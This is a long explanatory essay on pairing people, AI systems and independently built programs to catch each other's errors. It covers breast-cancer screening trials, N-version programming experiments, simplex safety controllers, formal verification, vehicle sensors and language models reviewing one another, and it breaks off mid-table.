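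Further tests show which of the recalled women have cancer. A cancer that the readers miss may cause symptoms before the woman's next screen (an interval cancer) or show up at that screen. Researchers can then return to the original images and see who, if anyone, had flagged it. This method is imperfect because some of these cancers were too small to see at the first screen or had not yet formed. Many studies also leave out the follow-up. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens, and only seven had checked the women who got the all-clear against a cancer registry.

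A second human reader helps detect more breast cancers. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, studied about 258,000 Danish mammograms. The first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers found within two years, while two readers with arbitration caught 73.9%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly clear, was about 98% in both cases. An AI can replace the second reader without loss only if it helps the first reader reach the higher detection rate, which is harder than matching one reader.

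### Three ways to add an AI

A screening service can replace the second human reader with the AI and have people arbitrate when the AI and the remaining reader disagree. It can use the AI for triage, where the AI's score for each mammogram determines whether one person or two will read it. Or it can keep both human readers and add the AI as an extra reader, which flags some of the women they have cleared for another human review.

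These arrangements fail in different ways. An AI used as an extra reader can add recalls but can't cancel one, so it should not cause a missed cancer unless the human readers become less careful. Under triage, only one person reads the mammograms of women with low AI scores, so a cancer is missed if the AI scores it low and that reader overlooks it. When the AI replaces the second reader, a cancer that only the AI flags is caught only if the arbitrators decide to recall the woman.

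On average, the studies in Sossavi, Roy and Molière's review found about as many cancers with AI as with two human readers. Triage cut the number of initial human readings by 44% to 70% in most of the studies that tried it. Replacing the second reader with AI halved these readings, but in two large studies it also roughly quadrupled the cases that needed arbitration. Most of these results come from simulations on old mammograms. The researchers also set the triage thresholds to preserve each programme's past detection rate, so it isn't surprising that detection stayed the same.

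One German simulation in the review had no arbitration and recalled a woman if either the AI or the radiologist objected. It found 115 cancers, the same number as two radiologists had, but recalls rose from 2,390 to as many as 4,551. Letting either checker stop a decision tends to increase recalls, but it usually finds more cancers too.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The strongest evidence for triage comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual two readers. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists were supposed to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless they found an obvious false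 alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure but does not establish whether it was better.

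The rise in sensitivity is easier to interpret alongside the number of cancers that screening found. This was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), which also gives a 44% reduction in reading workload. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

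6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Even if the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity with AI would have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer appearing afterwards. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, and finding them earlier may help, but others might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that harmless growths explain most of the improvement.

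In MASAI, about nine women in ten had AI scores low enough that only one radiologist read their images. Two radiologists read the rest, and both could see the AI's marks before deciding. The trial therefore didn't test an independent second reading. Nobody recorded separate verdicts from a person and an AI on the same images, so the trial can't show how often the two miss the same cancer. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest cases to two people. It does show that the combined system can work, and that a service can save a lot of work by varying the number of reviewers per case.

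Detection was also higher with AI outside trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of about 463,000 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

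### An AI in place of the second reader

To tell whether a person and an AI miss different cancers, researchers need a separate verdict from each. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran an AI made by Google on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five UK screening services and compared its answers with the human readers' original decisions. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round. The AI had flagged 54.1% of these cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. The AI also raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.3% compared with the reader's 95.2%.

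The AI flagged 231 cancers that neither human reader had flagged, while the second reader flagged 40 that the first reader and the AI had missed. On these images, the AI complemented the first reader considerably better than the second reader did. This may be partly because the AI recalled more women. At four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which may also have made the two readers more likely to miss the same cancers.

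Even so, the AI and the first reader missed the same cancers much more often than chance would predict. The first reader missed 56.3% of the cancers and the AI missed 45.9%, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 26%. Together they flagged about 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, out of some 17 per 1,000 that eventually appeared, so both missed about 41%. Many of those cancers were probably invisible to anyone at the time. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern in software, where some inputs are hard for every program.

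In the simulation, replacing the second reader with AI reduced human readings before arbitration by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. The reduction fell short of half because the AI could not process some mammograms, such as those of women with implants, so two people still had to read them. Arbitration readings rose by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Kelly and colleagues counted each arbitration reading as five ordinary ones and found that total reading time fell by 32%. However, arbitration makes up a larger share of the remaining work, and fewer people can do it in services that let radiographers do only ordinary readings.

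In the simulation, the pair also detected about 18% more cancers than two human readers. But this figure counts the cancers that at least one of the pair flagged, and a flag helps a woman only if the arbitrators agree to recall her.

### When arbitrators overrule the AI

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with real arbitrators in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They identified which mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres would need arbitration, first with the original two human readers and then with the AI in place of the second. Then 22 experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases.

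After arbitration, one person and one AI caught 49.2% of cancers, and two people caught 48.0%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% with two people. The AI arrangement was therefore "non-inferior", meaning that any loss of accuracy was very likely smaller than five percentage points, the limit chosen in advance.

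For a service short of radiologists, this is a good result. It is more disappointing as a way of finding cancer early, because arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage:

| Share of cancers flagged | Two people, before arbitration | Person and AI, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next round | 12.8% | 34.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |

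The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged as having cancer. The original screening had caught 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next round. The arbitrators also overruled 2,307 of the AI's false alarms. Only about 4% of the AI flags they rejected concerned a woman with cancer, but an arbitrator has no way of knowing at the time which rejections are wrong.

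Not all 93 decisions were unreasonable. Experts had marked the true position of the cancer in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI had pointed to the wrong place. It was right about the woman but wrong about the evidence, and the arbitrators were right to see nothing suspicious where it pointed. In 44 cases it had marked the cancer correctly in at least one view, though in 20 of them it had also marked other areas that were harmless. Such extra marks may have made the correct one less convincing. (In the remaining four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had found one of them.)

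Earlier mammograms also mattered. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with half of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. Unlike the AI, the arbitrators could compare the old and new images. An area that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, so dismissing it is generally sensible, even though some cancers grow slowly. The AI also drew boxes on the image without giving reasons or a score. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" it, and only five trusted it more than that.

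The readers in London knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, but a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD found a similar pattern in live screening. Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed every case that at least one of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared the panel's decisions according to which of the three had flagged the case in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*.

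| Who flagged the case | Cases | Recalled by the panel | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by only one radiologist as a woman flagged by only the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, cancer was more than six times as common in the AI's group. The panel may still have been right not to recall many more of the AI's cases, because it had presumably picked out the most suspicious ones, and the rest may have contained few cancers. But about one in 100 of the AI's solo flags led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 200 for a single radiologist,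 even though the panel recalled a much smaller share of the AI's cases.

I think the most likely explanation is simple.

The arbitrators had the same training as the first reader and looked at the same image. Cancers that only the AI flags are usually hard for people to see, so an arbitrator will often repeat the first reader's opinion. As a result, a person and an AI can perform barely better than two people after arbitration, even if each catches many cancers the other misses.

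Giving the AI the final say would miss some cancers that readers had caught. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) describes a test on women whom readers had already decided to recall. At one threshold, an AI would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%.

New evidence could settle more disagreements correctly than another look at the same image. An ultrasound scan could help resolve a disputed mammogram, as a time card helped resolve a disputed face match. Warren and colleagues mention extra imaging or an earlier follow-up appointment for some women, and sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident. They also suggest showing a confidence value for each mark and telling readers later which patients had cancer. Their study did not test any of these changes.

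A much larger trial may show how arbitrators behave when they work with an AI every day. The NHS will invite nearly 700,000 women to join a study of AI as a second reader, according to BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening* (2026).

### A further look after two people have agreed

A screening service in Aberdeen kept both human readers and used an AI to double-check their all-clears. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the project, GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women in 2023. The readers could not see the AI's result while they made their routine decision. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again with the AI's marks.

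This happened in 1,345 cases. The senior readers recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of those had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 other cancers. Finding each additional cancer therefore took about 122 further reviews and five recalls. Cancer was about as common among the 55 women as among those recalled routinely.

A person had already reviewed four of the 11 cancers in ordinary arbitration and decided against recall. The new reviewers may have caught them because they had the AI's marks, had more experience or were told to recall women even for subtle changes that might indicate cancer.

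The readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of cases, which led to seven recalls and three cancer diagnoses. When they took one to two minutes, they recalled 17% of the women. Readers spend more time on images that look suspicious, so longer reviews would not necessarily have found more cancers. More than half of the women they did not recall had earlier mammograms showing no notable change. The same finding probably misled some of the London arbitrators. The three-year follow-up is not yet available, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 dismissed cases were cancers.

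The extra reviews added about 6% to human readings. De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing the second reader with the AI whenever the AI agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need a recall. Together with the extra reviews, this would have reduced human readings by up to 31% and still found all 11 additional cancers. The simulation assumed that the first reader would work just as carefully knowing that no second person would look. The experiments on shared monitoring give some reason to doubt that assumption.

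An earlier project had a similar yield. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng et al., 2023) reported 24 more cancers and 70 more recalls among about 28,800 women.

### How people treat an AI's opinion

Arbitrators who dismiss correct flags seem to show the opposite of automation bias. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that the opinion comes from an AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The radiologists saw marks from a first reader, which was an AI in half of the cases and a radiologist in the other half. The researchers chose at random whether to tell them which.

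When second readers knew that the first reader was an AI, they corrected one of its errors in 19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. The odds of a correct final decision were also about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI, after accounting for whether that opinion was right. The students who checked a robot's circuit-board inspections did the opposite, but that robot was much more reliable. The breast-screening AI wrongly flagged more than a quarter of healthy breasts, and the radiologists had read a summary of its accuracy and common failures, so they had good reason to expect mistakes.

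The extra care did not make up for the AI's false alarms. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. The second readers also rejected 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly, but none that a radiologist had marked. In seven of those cases they knew that the marks came from an AI, and in the other six they did not, so prejudice against AI is probably not the main explanation. Most of the 13 cancers were small or faint, and the AI's false alarms elsewhere may have made its correct marks easier to dismiss.

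These radiologists knew they were in a study, saw far more cancers than they would in normal screening and had no earlier mammograms for comparison, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the rates themselves. That difference suggests that organisations should tell reviewers when an opinion comes from an AI, but that doing so won't by itself stop them from rejecting correct warnings.

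### When nobody finds out who was right

The original screening had missed 80 of the 93 cancers that the London arbitrators dismissed, and these were found only later. Without the follow-up, the AI's flags on those women would have counted as false alarms, and the arbitrators' decisions to reject them would have counted as correct.

Many decisions have no such follow-up. If an AI flags a benefit refusal as a mistake and a reviewer upholds the refusal, the claimant may never appeal. An employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The organisation can count how often the person and the AI disagree, but can't tell from that count which of them was right.

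Screening services also cannot tell in the short term which of an AI's flags are cancers. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI alongside normal screening at 12 London sites across two services, without letting it affect patients. The AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall at the two services, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set its threshold using images from 2016, and by 2023 both the equipment and the readers' habits had changed. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a guide and made the AI less sensitive. It then flagged fewer women, but they could not tell from the recall rate whether the lost flags were false alarms or cancers.

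An organisation can get some of the missing outcomes by fully investigating a random sample of the warnings that its reviewers have rejected. In the London study, a sample of 200 rejected warnings would have contained about eight cancers, enough to show that arbitrators were dismissing real cancers. The sample has to be random because reviewers who choose the cases will tend to pick the ones they already doubt. For benefit decisions, someone could collect new documents and decide each sampled claim again, without seeing either earlier verdict.

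Dembrower and colleagues' comparison takes less work, because it needs outcomes only for cases that the organisation has followed up anyway. A bank could record whether a person or an AI first flagged each payment it investigates, and whether the investigation finds fraud. If reviewers pursue far fewer of the AI's flags than of people's, but the ones they pursue turn out to be fraud much more often, the bank has a reason to investigate some of the AI flags it would normally dismiss.

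The AI's ability to detect what people miss may be harder to reproduce elsewhere. Developers can train a screening AI on confirmed cancers, including some that readers overlooked. Where outcomes stay unknown, they may have only reviewers' past decisions to train on, and the AI will tend to repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Pairing it with one of the same reviewers could still save time but would add little protection.

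## Separately built programs and systems that differ in kind

Pairing a person with an AI works best when different cases are hard for each. Software engineers have sought the same benefit by having separate teams each write their own version of a program, or by pairing a complicated system with a simpler one that works differently. Separately written programs share many mistakes. The simpler system tends to share fewer with the complicated one, but it usually checks only part of the job.

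### How N-version programming works

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs for the same specification. The teams do not discuss their work, and each program must pass an acceptance test. In use, every program receives the same input, and a voter, normally a much simpler program, outputs the answer most of them gave.

The voter has to tolerate small differences, as the monitors in flight computers do. When only two programs are used and they disagree, there is no majority, so the designers have to choose a safe response. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable panels that give a wing extra lift, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much for too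 long. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson's experiment, published in 1986, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote the decision-making part of a simplified anti-missile system. Each program took up to 100 points from a simulated radar and determined whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students could consult textbooks but not each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

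The 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. The researchers compared the answers with those of another program that had already run on several million test cases, and counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs.

At least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

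Working at different universities did not keep students from making the same mistakes. In the first analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but checked for only one of the two possible values, 0 and 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

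Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote, an improvement of about 17 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led trios to fail on only about one in a million inputs. The real trios failed roughly 40 times as often.

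The reply answered critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, one of the method's inventors, who blamed the faults on casual student programming and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had also found that the programs did not fail independently.

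The critics were probably right that the process matters. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later experiment by Cai and colleagues, with better training and stable specifications, found far fewer joint failures. The size of the overlap in failures in one experiment is therefore hard to apply to another.

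### The same test with AI coding agents

Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, because writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with its original specification. They asked 23 models, running in five coding tools, to write the program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

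Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. This ratio understates how similar the programs were, because one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for about three-quarters of the predicted joint failures. A program that fails so often will fail alongside others fairly often by chance. Among programs written in the same language, joint failures ranged from about 17 times the prediction for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

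Most of the shared failures came from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several coding tools.

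Ron and colleagues attribute many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Their detailed results point mostly to the hard parts. The circle mistake came from misunderstanding geometry, and it affected more programs than a real ambiguity about how to compare nearly equal angles. Knight and Leveson also thought none of the common faults in their experiment came from an unclear specification.

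The researchers formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and let each trio vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this improvement came from outvoting the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173. Voting helped less with mistakes that many programs shared, and the proportion with no failures rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. But it did give useful protection against an unlucky choice of program, since even the worst trio failed on only 419 inputs.

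### Why another study found less benefit

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently.

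A vote among programs from a single model captured less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The most reliable pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

These results are closer to those of Ron and colleagues than they look. Ron and colleagues compared their trios with the average program, and no trio could have beaten the best program there either, because 27 of the programs never failed. They also counted individual failing inputs, so a program that is wrong on 400 inputs in a million looks almost perfect, whereas Nogueira and colleagues class a program as unreliable if it fails one of about 30 tests. Finally, Ron and colleagues used a single specification, so one misunderstanding about circles could shape their whole result. The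 224 problems used by Nogueira and colleagues give a broader picture.

Nogueira and colleagues chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard for the models used in the selection. They left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and several of the 12 they tested were small or already old when the study appeared. The exact percentages may therefore not apply well to the best current models, but the other experiment also found that models share mistakes.

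Voting makes more sense when no one can identify the best program in advance. If a company can test several models on many similar problems, it may do better to use the best one alone. In the repeated anti-missile experiment, by contrast, all 48 programs had passed 200 tests, so those tests could not distinguish a flawless program from the one that later failed 10,469 times.

A low measured overlap can also be misleading. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying fault. In a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of working out where the values were. Those programs might all fail together on a new set of inputs.

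### Pairing a person's program with an AI's

Almeida and colleagues paired programs from 14 AI models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before language models were common. They used three simple mathematical problems and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. That rule suits an emergency shutdown that either program can trigger, but not a calculation, because a user who gets two different answers can't tell which one is right.

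The researchers measured how much less often a pair of programs fails together than a single program fails. For one problem, among programs with an average failure rate of one in 10,000, pairs written by people failed 168 times less often than single programs. The figure was about 3,300 for pairs written by AI and 6,300 for mixed pairs, with one program from each. In some groups, mixed pairs failed less often than they would have if the two programs' failures were independent. People's and AI's programs tended to fail on different inputs. On about three-quarters of the tests for this problem, roughly 43% of the programs written by people failed, compared with only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models.

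These ratios are easy to misread. Most programs in such reliable groups are perfect, so the ratio depends on a few faulty ones. Pairing a program with a weak one can also make the ratio enormous. When the researchers paired human programs with those from smaller AI models, the ratio for the same problem reached 2.9 million in one group, but nearly all of that reliability came from the human program. The AI models may also have seen these old contest problems during training. A company that wants a human program today may get one that its programmers wrote with AI help.

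Using different programming languages helped AI pairs considerably in Almeida and colleagues' study and a little in Nogueira and colleagues', but it left the main shared mistake in place in Ron and colleagues'. One possible explanation is that changing the language can remove language-specific errors, such as a number too large for its storage space, but won't correct a wrong idea about circles.

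### A learned controller with a simple backup

The programs described so far all do the same job, but a second system can be useful while doing much less. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains a design in which a capable controller that nobody has proved safe runs alongside a simple safe one, and a monitor switches control between them. The capable controller is often a learned model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not need the same abilities. It only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify.

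Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second. Ten times a second, a monitor measures the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead. The distance needed to stop is

v² ÷ 2a

where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. If the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2.25 metres to stop from top speed. It can also travel 0.3 metres before the next measurement. At top speed, the monitor therefore has to hand control to the backup, which simply brakes, as soon as the distance falls below 2.55 metres.

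If the robot heads for a shelf at full speed and its distance measurements are 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 metres, the backup takes over at the third measurement and stops the robot 15 centimetres short of the shelf. Waiting for a fourth would cause a collision. The main advantage of this approach is that the designers do not have to predict why the learned controller might drive at a shelf.

Some errors escape both systems. If the distance sensor shows 5 metres when the shelf is 2 metres away, the monitor will not act. On a wet floor the robot may brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared and need 3 metres to stop, so the backup will take over too late. The robot can also deliver the wrong box without coming near an obstacle. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in driving, where safety monitors mostly check whether the car will hit something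 or leave the drivable area. They don't usually check whether a high-level command still lets the car complete its route and avoid restricted areas.

Designers could allow for wet floors by assuming weaker brakes, but this would cause more false stops. If they assumed a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the backup would take control 4.8 metres from any obstacle at top speed, and the robot could hardly use a crowded aisle. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for a mobile robot by using several verified controllers and recalculating the safe region as conditions change. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults.

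The same arrangement can work for AI agents. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, a rules engine controls when the system switches from AI agents to conventional software that engineers have validated. For an agent that pays invoices, the monitor could check the amount and the account number, and the backup could simply hold the payment until someone looks at it.

### Generated code with an analyser or a proof

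When an AI writes software, the second system can be a static analyser, a program that reads code without running it and looks for particular kinds of fault, such as writing data past the end of a list. The organisation can block the release until a programmer has dealt with any warnings from the analyser. Ghanem argues that such tools do not share a language model's tendencies, so their main weakness is how little they cover. For example, an analyser that looks only for memory errors will not detect that a website shows customers each other's invoices.

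Formal verification can cover many more inputs than testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Someone writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a proof checker accepts the program only if there is a valid proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) compares the two methods on 500 real software problems that the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix. A quarter of the fixes that passed the tests still violated the formal specification on some input. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the share of problems it solved from 85% to 95%, while a structured description in ordinary language did not remove the hidden errors. However, the researchers produced their specifications from problems with a known correct fix, which a company with a new problem does not have.

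If an AI writes the specification as well as the program, both may contain the same misunderstanding. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote specifications for faulty programs. In some cases the specification described what the faulty program did instead of the written requirement, so the verifier accepted the fault. Failed verification was more common, and only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a valid specification that matched the requirement.

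A specification can also be too weak. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore separates a proof checker's approval from the question of whether the specification expresses what the user wanted. It would help to have someone write the specification from the original requirement before seeing the code.

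### Vehicles with different sensors

Many self-driving vehicles use cameras along with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting the radar. Software combines the measurements, and if one sensor fails or disagrees with the rest, the vehicle can rely on the others, slow down or stop.

These sensors back each other up only in part. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes this as "incomplete" redundancy, because each type of sensor preserves different parts of the information the vehicle needs. Radar can help detect a car ahead when the camera fails, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. Redundancy can also vary around the vehicle. Three sensors may cover the road ahead and only one a rear corner, so the total number of sensors is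 a poor guide to whether the vehicle can safely change lanes after a failure.

Some faults affect the combined picture even when every sensor seems to be working. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen images, delays and calibration errors among them. A lidar mounted one degree out of line will show an object 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side. If data arrives a fifth of a second late, a vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second has moved 5 metres since the measurement. Adding another sensor will not necessarily fix either problem, especially if its data passes through the same software, so the vehicle also needs separate checks of timing and alignment.

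### When the specification is wrong

A mistake in the specification causes the same error in every version that follows it. Suppose the law bases a benefit on a claimant's income over the past month, but the specification says to use the past year. Three teams could each write a flawless program, and all three would calculate the same wrong payment. The voter would find no disagreement, and a proof would confirm that each program met the specification.

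One remedy is to have two people write separate specifications from the original requirement and compare them before programming starts. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this in a formal language and found mistakes in the specifications. They contrast it with an experiment that used three specifications in different languages, all written by the same person. If that person had misread the requirement, all three would probably have contained the same error.

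People still have to decide what the specification should require. Ghanem argues that this decision belongs to whoever the system is for, because every automatic check assumes the specification is correct. In the benefits example, a lawyer could decide a few dozen real claims directly from the law, without seeing the specification, and compare the results with the programs' answers. Even a small sample would probably reveal that the programs were using the wrong period.

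### Choosing a system for the errors it adds

Turkmen and colleagues proved that picking the most accurate second system available is best if all the systems make errors independently, but it can be wrong when they don't. In their example, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got a medical question wrong, while a group of models from four companies, with an average of 72%, got it right. One question is weak evidence, but on three collections of test questions, their selection method also did better than choosing by accuracy. The method builds the group one model at a time, each time adding the model that contributes the most new information.

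An organisation can apply the same idea with simple counts. Suppose a company plants 200 harmful payments among its invoices and its AI reviewer misses 30 of them. Of these, 18 go to a fraudulent bank account, eight are duplicates and four are for goods that never arrived. The company tests three possible second systems, any of which could stop a payment:

| Second system | Caught out of all 200 | Caught out of the 30 that the AI reviewer missed |
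|---|---|---|
| Another AI model | 170 | 7 |
| Comparison with a list of verified accounts | 50 | 18 |
| Search for duplicate invoices | 40 | 8 |

The other AI model is by far the most accurate check, but it mostly catches payments that the first reviewer has already stopped. The account comparison finds only a quarter of the planted errors, yet it adds more than twice as much protection as the other model. With the account comparison in place, 12 errors remain. The duplicate search catches eight of them and the other AI model would catch at most seven, so the duplicate search should be added next.

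The company also has to count false stops, because a rule that blocked every payment would catch all 30 errors. It may want to give more weight to errors that cost more or are harder to reverse. Checking the last four payments requires evidence that isn't on the invoice, such as a warehouse record showing whether the goods arrived.

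## One language model checking another

In the invented payment example, a second AI model mostly caught errors that the first had already caught. In experiments, real language models also overlap a good deal in the errors they catch. How much they overlap depends on which model does the checking and what it sees first.

### What the reviewer sees

The simplest arrangement is to ask a model to review its answer in the same conversation, where it has the request, its own draft and everything that led up to it. In a new conversation, the same model gets only what the organisation passes on, which may or may not include the original request. The organisation can also use a different model and give it either the whole conversation or only selected material. In a panel, several models judge the same item and a program counts their votes.

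*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a single reviewer with ten variants of the arrangements. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote 30 pieces in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each. Reviewers listed the faults they found, and a program matched their lists against the 150 planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reported faults that matched a planted error.

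| Reviewer | F1, with the original request | F1, draft only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 27.1% | – |
| Claude, same session, second round of review | 21.7% | – |
| Claude, fresh session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google, cheaper) | 24.0% | 27.0% |

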